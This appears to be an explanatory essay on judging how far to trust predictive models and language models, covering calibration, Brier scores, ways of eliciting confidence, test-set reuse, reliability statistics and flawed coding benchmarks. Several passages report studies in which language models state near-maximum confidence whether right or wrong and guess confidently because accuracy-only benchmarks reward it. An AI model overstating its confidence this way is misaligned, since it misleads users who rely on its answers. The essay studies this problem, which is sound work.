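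The Brier score has a meaning for decisions too. Clinics that disagree about how bad a missed case is will set different thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use an old result that the Brier score is, apart from a constant factor, the average cost of a model's errors over all such trade-offs, if each clinic treats the scores as probabilities. Critics had objected that this average includes trade-offs no doctor would accept, so Flores and colleagues propose a version limited to a plausible range. Few researchers use either. With a language model's help, Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score, while accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three. (Whether good decisions need calibrated scores at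 all is a separate dispute.)

All these measures describe groups of outputs, even though the number appears beside a single one. Suppose 5,000 patients score 0.02 and 100 of them are ill, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 20 of the 5,000 take steroids and 4 of those 20 are ill, a risk of 20%. The man's 98% would then be correct for the whole group with his score but far too high for the patients in it who take steroids, of whom only 80% are well.

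### Getting a number out of a language model

Unlike the clinic's model, which is designed to produce a score, a language model produces text. Researchers have found several ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and these methods can give different scores for the same answer.

#### Token probabilities

A language model builds its answer from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each token adds another factor. Testers often correct for this by taking the root that matches the number of tokens, which in this example is the cube root, 0.88.

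A model's confidence in a single output is the probability that it will produce those words, which is different from the probability that they are true. If a model divides its probability between "1912", "in 1912" and "the year 1912", each gets a low probability although all three give the same answer. A popular misconception can get a high probability because it is common in the text the model learned from. The measured confidence also depends on the tester's choices, such as which tokens count as the answer. Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities.

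#### A number stated in words

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model and gives a number that people can read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that this number is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. But it is itself generated text, so it changes with the wording of the request. It also depends on whether the model contains information about its own likely errors and whether the number expresses that information.

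Small models can have information about whether an answer is right and fail to express it in their stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. Larger models may behave differently.

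#### Agreement across repeated answers

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Since the same answer can appear in different words, researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate the *semantic entropy*:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers are 1912, two are 1913 and one is 1921, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

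This method catches arbitrary errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. But repeated answers can share a mistake. When they asked the same model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and the correct answer is 1. A model that returned 2 every time would have an entropy of 0 and pass the test, as Robodebt would have. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, because models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions.

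Disagreement between repeated outputs can be harmless if a question has several good answers. Repetition also multiplies the compute needed, which matters more for an agent on a two-hour task than for a one-line answer.

### High scores far from the training data

A score can be most extreme where the model has the least evidence. Suppose a simple model estimates the chance of disease from one blood marker x, on a scale where 0 is the point at which half the patients are ill:

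score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

All the patients in the model's training data had values between −3 and 3. At 3 the score is 0.95. If a new patient's value is 10, the score is 0.99995, although this value is far outside the training range and may be a laboratory error. The score rises with distance from the dividing line and does not depend on how many patients in the training data had similar values.

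Neural networks can have the same problem. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) proposes a fix that checks each new case against the training data. The method looks for neighbours, which are training cases within a fixed distance of the new one in both their inputs and the network's internal activity. If every neighbour has the predicted label, the system returns "I know". If only some do, it returns "I may know". If none do, or there are no neighbours, it returns "I don't know".

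If the distance is too small, no case has neighbours and the output is always "I don't know", while if it is too large, neighbourhoods include cases of every kind and the output is always "I may know". Using a fixed number of nearest cases instead would avoid empty neighbourhoods, but those cases would count as neighbours however different they were from the case being assessed.

When a model gives a patient a 0.5 probability of being ill, it may be because half of all patients with the same recorded details are ill, which researchers call *aleatoric* uncertainty. It may also be because the model has little information about such patients, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some patients with the same recorded details will still be ill while others are not.

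Virani and colleagues' check would flag the blood marker of 10. It would probably return "I know" for the man on steroids, because steroid use isn't among the inputs.

### How well current models' confidence tracks correctness

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks then used to classify images were often overconfident, and that dividing the values behind their scores by a single constant corrected much of the problem. This is a form of relabelling, like the repair to Forecaster B. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text, but much less so after *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs.

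Developers now rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 15 models stated in their answers to 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. A quarter of the questions were meant to have unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest tested spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of exact words from well-known books. Each model chose one of four answers and gave the probability that its choice was right. A human volunteer did the same, with internet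 access and one minute per question.

The study's main measure, the Brier score, reflects accuracy as well as how well stated confidence matches outcomes. The last column below helps separate the two by giving the Brier score each participant would have received by stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. This is the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy |
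|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini Pro's score comes from being right more often. Varying its confidence from question to question improved Gemini Pro's score by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the human. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating the same probability every time. Most of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little connection to whether it was right.

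ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it sounds. A random guesser is wrong three times in four, and an outcome that lopsided is easier to predict than a model's mixture of successes and failures. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, but its confidence still carried information, because it beat the score it would have got from a constant.

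The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually gave a confidence of 25% but picked the right answer far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. With only 50 questions of each kind and one human volunteer, small differences in the table mean little. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and companies have since replaced the strongest models it tested.

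A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern occurs when confidence varies less than accuracy. For example, a model that states 80% for everything is overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time. These errors offset each other when averaged, so the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy could be close to zero despite both.

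In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents, calibration had improved more consistently than discrimination.

### Why accuracy rewards confident guessing

People often call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the first stage of training makes these confident errors likely and that the usual way of marking tests then discourages developers from removing them.

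#### Errors from learning to predict text

In the first stage a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that gives statements probabilities can do the judging as well, if someone accepts every statement whose probability is above a certain level. They prove that the two error rates are linked. Leaving out some terms that are usually small:

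share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot judge them without having seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the result implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the data contain no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the result, which did not cover questions or answers such as "I don't know".

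In that title, "calibrated" has the unusual meaning that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs in the data. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would not be calibrated in this sense, yet the confidence it stated in its remaining answers could still match how often they were right. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucinations are inevitable in a finished product. For example, a system that combined a database of answers with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

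#### A penalty for wrong answers

Later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for doing so. On such tests, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, so a model always has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it abstains.

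They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, and marking it as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points.

If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

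OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below show the results of applying the penalty rule to the two models' figures, although neither model was warned about penalties.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
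| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

Overall, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

#### Telling models the penalty

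In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple method in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and gives no answer if they aren't.

When the instructions did not mention marking, this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy also fell for all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have rejected a method that removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

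The check also helped when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, but Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for that condition so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result shows that a second attempt is useful, but not that the same safeguard helps under every marking scheme.

The experiment also measures overconfidence without asking the models to state their confidence as a number. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Without the consistency check, all four models had negative scores at this penalty, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct. With a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher than all four. The warnings had some effect, because the models abstained more often as the penalty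 rose.

#### How far new marking rules would help

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. A test that doesn't state one is closer to ordinary use, where a model must respond sensibly to unstated stakes. Their three categories also treat all errors alike, although a wrong load limit for a lift is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. They also leave no room for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912".

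Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep existing marks and add a calibration score to every table of results. They consider this compatible with the penalty proposal. A calibration score would reveal overconfidence at every level, whereas a penalty tests one target at a time. But a model that copied Forecaster A would get a perfect calibration score, so the tables would also need a measure of discrimination.

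Developers can also change the rewards in training without waiting for the tests to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a model trained this way would still drop in accuracy rankings, which is why they want to change the rankings.

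How much those rankings influence developers is less certain. The experiments show what scoring by accuracy rewards, but nobody has compared developers working under different marking rules. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so accuracy on this test can't have been OpenAI's only concern.

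A penalty for errors also works only if a model's confidence discriminates, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the insurer's language model would be right on 60 of 100 claims, and it scores 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. If its confidence is 60% for every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but its best choice is to answer none of them and score 0. If its confidence is instead high on only 50 claims, and it is right on 90% of those, it can answer just those 50, getting 45 right and 5 wrong, and score 45 − 15 = 30.

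## How confident testing can make us in a model

The insurer's language model was right on 45 of the 50 claims where its confidence was high. If those 50 claims are the only evidence, the insurer can't be sure the model will get 90% of the next batch right. The usual 95% confidence interval for 45 out of 50 runs from about 78% to 97%. This interval expresses the tester's statistical confidence, which depends on the amount of evidence. It is separate from the model's stated confidence in any one claim.

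Statistical confidence depends on how much evidence we have about a model, whether the model is good or bad. Nobody has much evidence yet about a new model, however good it is. The 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays, which gave strong evidence that the model did poorly at the hospital studied.

### What a held-out sample guarantees

A developer needs data to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy. Grote and colleagues explain that using the same data for both tends to make the estimate too high, because the model that fits the data best has usually fitted some chance patterns in it too. Developers therefore hold back some of the data, called a test set, for estimating accuracy.

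The success rate on the test set is a fair estimate of future accuracy under two conditions. The cases must be a random sample from the population in which people will use the model, and nobody may have used them to choose it. Each test case is then like a toss of a biased coin whose chance of landing heads is the model's accuracy. This holds for a short formula and for a large neural network alike, so the tester doesn't need to understand the model. To keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ, it is enough to have this many cases:

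n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Estimating a model's performance to within 5 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence, takes 738 test cases. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400. Cases held back for testing can't be used to build the model.

The guarantee applies before the tester draws a sample. If she follows this procedure, she will rarely get a misleading sample, but the sample she draws may still be misleading, and the result may not show it.

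### Using the test set again

Suppose the insurer tries 50 models on the same 100 claims. Each has a true accuracy of 80%, and they make their errors independently. The best will typically score 88% or 89%, by luck alone.

If the insurer chose all 50 models before looking at any results, a larger test set solves the problem. The formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) replaces 2/δ with 2T/δ for T models. For 50 models, the required test set grows only from 738 cases to 1,521.

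This correction fails when earlier results influence which model comes next. Someone could submit many sets of random guesses, note which ones happened to beat chance, and combine those by majority vote. The combination would score well on the test set despite having no ability. Keeping the test cases secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores reveal information about them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares the possible errors for k models and n test cases. They are on the order of √(log k ÷ n) if the choice of models is independent of the test set, and can reach √(k ÷ n) if it isn't. For 100 models and 10,000 cases, these are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee becomes meaningless once the number of models chosen this way reaches the number of test cases.

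Using test data to choose a model's settings seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on separate data with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark. In most cases, though, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of models hardly changed. They also report that when other researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by between 3% and 15%. The drop was mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the models kept roughly the same order. Each search in the 2026 experiment covered only 30 combinations of settings (100 in one check), so it is weaker evidence about benchmarks that developers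 have consulted for years.

Benchmarks that report several scores may be more vulnerable, because a model has more ways to come first. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of existing models. They counted a false winner when a combination came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. The attack produced one in 49% of trials when they could see only new records on the overall score, and in 95% when they could also see results for separate tasks. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

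*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using the old set only to choose models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a "reusable holdout", which limits what the analyst can learn from each use of the holdout data. An easier remedy for a buyer is to test the finished model on a random sample of her own recent cases, which the developer has never had and which come from the population she cares about.

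### 299 trials without a failure

Engineers often make a claim with two numbers, such as "at least 99% reliable, with 95% confidence", where the first number describes the system and the second describes the test.

If a system succeeds on each independent trial with probability R, its chance of succeeding on all of n trials is R^n. A system that is right exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99^299 chance of passing 299 trials, which is just under 0.05, and a worse system has a smaller chance. So if a tester decides in advance to accept only systems that pass all 299, she will accept one that is no better than 99% less than one time in 20. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, write the general relation for a confidence level C as:

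C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

| Success rate to show | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the claimed failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

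The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for rare failures the logarithm of R is close to minus the failure rate. This gives the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 300 trials, that is 1%. The rule is too rough for very small samples. If the clinic's model had been right about all four patients on steroids, a tester using the exact formula could claim only that it is at least 47% accurate for such patients.

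The 95% is not the probability that this system is good enough. As Kalra and Paddock point out, once the data have been collected, the true rate either lies in the claimed range or doesn't. To calculate a probability, we would need a view of how good such systems tend to be, as well as the test data.

Failing the test doesn't show that a system is bad, either. One with a true success rate of 99.5% is better than the claim requires but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester who wants to allow one failure must plan for 473 trials from the start. If the developer repairs the fault and runs the same 299 cases again, they no longer count as a fresh test because they helped to shape the system.

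### Failures too rare to test for

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

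That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths during the test. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Non-fatal crashes are much more common, so 1.6 million miles without any crash would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than people do. The fleet could drive that in a month, which would provide almost no evidence about its death rate. Small samples also cause the wide ranges in METR's time horizon estimates.

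Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied more extreme requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft systems. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is:

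t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A tester who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, she would need to have watched a billion, which is about 114,000 years for a single machine. A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would shorten the test, but then most of her confidence would come from that belief. In one published example, a tester who wants even odds on a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the conclusion before she starts.

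Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains, because testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

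### When the test is wrong

More trials narrow the interval around whatever the test measures. They don't help if it measures the wrong thing.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change is correct. Experts removed many faulty tasks before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that an OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

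In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this study. Some of those could accept wrong solutions. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

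OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Running the benchmark another 64 times would not show how much flawed tests lower the scores and how much prior exposure raises them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

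OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are faulty. Engineers judged 249 of them faulty, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. A buyer who gets a surprising score should therefore read some failed cases and some passed ones before paying for more runs.

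### Evidence beyond trials

Knowing how a model is designed can reveal a weakness that no trial has exposed. Anyone reading the clinic's formula could see how heavily it relies on one blood marker, and a doctor could then warn about steroids. This knowledge is good evidence of where the model will fail, but it doesn't show how often. It is also much harder to get for large neural networks. Grote and colleagues describe research into the inner mechanisms of these networks as young.

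Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual arguments from design add only modest confidence. If a development method has produced five successful systems out of five, a person with no prior opinion should give the next one a 6/7 (86%) chance of success. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the insurer could not multiply two models' error rates to find how often both would be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini see more promise in simple, separate safety mechanisms, and in arranging the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be almost perfect. UK nuclear industry guidance at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

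A developer can also introduce a system in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. The insurer could first compare its model's decisions with its staff's, without acting on the model's, and then let the model settle small claims before large ones. This produces evidence from real claims while limiting the cost of mistakes. The rule of three still applies, so 3,000 small claims without a serious error would support a failure rate below 0.1% for small claims, but would not test the model on large ones.

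Monitoring after release can catch distribution shift, which no earlier test can rule out, but it works slowly. Suppose the insurer's staff check 100 randomly chosen decisions a week and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If they accept about a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need roughly 800 checks, or eight weeks, to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

The clinic would have to follow up a random sample of the patients it sends home. Even then, because only about four patients in 1,000 take steroids, it would see around 75,000 patients before it had 299 on steroids. It therefore has good reason to act on what doctors already know about the drug and stop using the model for these patients.

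## A formal theory that joins the three, and the dispute over calibration

The clinic can measure its model's truth ratio, its calibration and the strength of the test evidence, but it can't tell from these separate figures whether to trust the model with referrals. Vashistha and Farahi proposed a theory that combines reliance, competence and confidence in one definition of trustworthiness. Under this theory, a model can be fully trustworthy for making decisions even if its probabilities are wrong. Other researchers dispute how far this helps in practice, because people who use a model often read its scores as probabilities.

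### The three conditions

The theory applies to decisions with two options and two possible outcomes, such as whether to refer a patient who may or may not be ill. Each combination of decision and outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is. If the clinic judges a missed case to be as bad as nine needless colonoscopies, it could give a missed case −9, a needless colonoscopy −1 and a correct decision 0. A model's *maximum expected utility* is the highest average utility per patient that the clinic can get by setting a threshold on that model's scores.

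A model is "U-trustworthy" for a set of tasks if it meets three conditions:

- Reliance: a best decision rule exists, and it takes the form of a threshold on the score.
- Competence: no other model has a higher maximum expected utility, for any of the utilities in the set.
- Confidence: a statistical test on data supports the claim of competence.

A model is competent in this sense if its decisions are as good as those of the *Bayes classifier*, a model that gives each patient's true probability of disease, given the inputs. No model with the same inputs can make better decisions. This kind of competence is judged by results, whereas Sosa's is an ability that bad conditions can hide.

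### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is p. Referring the patient has an expected harm of 1 − p, because the colonoscopy is needless if they are healthy. Sending them home has an expected harm of 9p. Referral is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.1, so a threshold of 0.10 suited the clinic. If a missed case were only as bad as three needless colonoscopies, the best threshold would be 0.25.

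Vashistha and Farahi give a general formula that also allows for the value of correct decisions:

threshold = (FP + TN) ÷ (FP + TN + FN + TP)

FP and FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and TP and TN are the values of a correct referral and a correct reassurance. The clinic's figures give a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10. Someone who cares only about accuracy would count every correct decision as 1 and every error as 0, which gives 0.5. The costs can also differ between people. A decision-maker might give more weight to a teenager's survival than to an older person's, and the threshold would then vary with age.

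### Why the right order is enough

A model is *properly ranked* if it puts patients in the same order as their true risks and gives equal scores to patients with equal risks. Vashistha and Farahi prove that any such model is competent, regardless of the numerical values of its scores.

For example, suppose four patients have true risks of 0.02, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30, and a model scores them all too high, at 0.05, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54. The clinic would refer the last two patients whether it applied a threshold of 0.10 to the true risks or a threshold of 0.23 to the model's scores. If the order is right, the patients who should have a colonoscopy are at the top of the list, and some threshold separates them from the rest. Using that threshold gives the same decisions, and therefore the same utility, as using the true risks.

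The result extends to a model that ranks patients correctly within each of two groups but not across them. Suppose one of the clinic's two laboratories reports slightly high values for the blood marker, so its patients get higher scores. If the clinic knows about the difference, it can still make the best decisions by setting a separate threshold for each laboratory. The result also covers a decision-maker who wants more members of one group to benefit, for example by reserving places for them. The best choice is still the people with the highest risk within each group, so correct ranking within groups is enough.

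AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases. Vashistha and Farahi prove that a model matches the AUC of the Bayes classifier exactly when it is properly ranked, so they recommend AUC as the measure of competence.

### Wrong numbers and a missing input

To show that calibration and competence can come apart, Vashistha and Farahi simulated 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each. Every case has three random inputs, and its true risk is:

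risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.5X1 − X2 + 0.5X3

They compared the true risks with the scores of two models. The *shifted model* uses z + 1 in place of z, so it gives a score of 73% to a case with a true risk of 50%. All its scores are too high, but they rank the cases in the correct order. The *two-input model* leaves out X3. Its scores are close to calibrated, but it gives the same score to cases with different risks.

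The values below follow from the formulas if each input has a standard deviation of 1 and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| | True risks | Shifted model | Two-input model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Correct decisions with a threshold of 0.5 | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| Correct decisions with the best threshold | 70% | 70% | 68% |

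A buyer who looked at calibration, the Brier score or accuracy at 0.5 would choose the two-input model. But with a threshold of 0.73, the shifted model makes exactly the same decisions as someone who knows the true risks. The two-input model can't do this at any threshold, because it lacks information.

Vashistha and Farahi describe the two-input model as "perfectly calibrated", which is not quite right. When 0.5X1 − X2 equals 2, the model gives a risk of 0.88. The true risk is 0.92 if X3 is 1 and 0.82 if X3 is −1. These average 0.87 rather than 0.88 because a probability near 1 has less room to rise than to fall. Averaging over all values of X3 also gives about 0.87. Below 50% the error reverses, and the model gives 0.12 when the true risk is about 0.13. The model is therefore overconfident by at most about one percentage point. Relabelling its scores would make it perfectly calibrated without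 improving its decisions at the best threshold, so the argument still holds.

Forecaster A showed that a calibrated model can be useless for choosing whom to refer. The simulation shows that, conversely, a badly calibrated model can support the best possible decisions.

### Predicting who owns a home

Vashistha and Farahi also tested their advice on real data from 48,660 households in the 2019 American Housing Survey. They used three models to predict which households owned their homes, based on facts such as income, age and education. The models were a logistic regression (a weighted formula), a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and k-nearest neighbours (which compares each household with the most similar ones in its data). In the main comparison, utility was the share of correct decisions at each model's best threshold.

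| | Random forest | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 ± 0.003 | 0.788 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.003 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 ± 0.005 | 0.736 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.004 |
| Brier score | 0.182 ± 0.001 | 0.177 ± 0.002 | 0.180 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum utility | 0.744 ± 0.004 | 0.739 ± 0.004 | 0.735 ± 0.004 |

Logistic regression scores best on accuracy and the Brier score, but the random forest has the best AUC and the highest maximum utility. Vashistha and Farahi conclude that AUC is the better guide for choosing a model.

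The random forest's lead in utility is 0.005, and each figure has an error of 0.004, so the table doesn't clearly show which model is better. A direct comparison on the same households might be more precise, but the paper reports no such figure. The lead also depends on the threshold. Moving it raised the random forest's share of correct decisions from 0.731 to 0.744, while logistic regression gained 0.003. If the accuracy row uses the ordinary threshold of 0.5, a user who kept that threshold would have done slightly better with logistic regression.

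They repeated the comparison with a penalty for each error, and the random forest stayed ahead. But the penalties were so small that, by their own formula, the best threshold for true probabilities moved only from 0.50 to 0.51. The test is therefore weak evidence about a clinic that needs a threshold of 0.10. In another experiment, they chose the number of neighbours by AUC or by accuracy and made the penalties depend on the householder's age. Choosing by AUC gave higher utility, but by no more than about 0.005, the full range of their graph's vertical axis.

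Results on other data are mixed. On records of Taiwanese companies, the random forest had an AUC of 0.928 for predicting bankruptcy and logistic regression only 0.576, but their maximum utilities were 0.971 and 0.968. Only about 3% of the companies failed, so a rule that never predicts failure is right about 97% of the time. A better ranking would add far more utility if a missed bankruptcy did more harm than a false alarm. On a set of breast cancer data, logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than the random forest (0.990 compared with 0.989) but a lower utility (0.961 compared with 0.966). Both differences are well within the error, so this result neither supports nor refutes the advice.

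### Problems with the conditions

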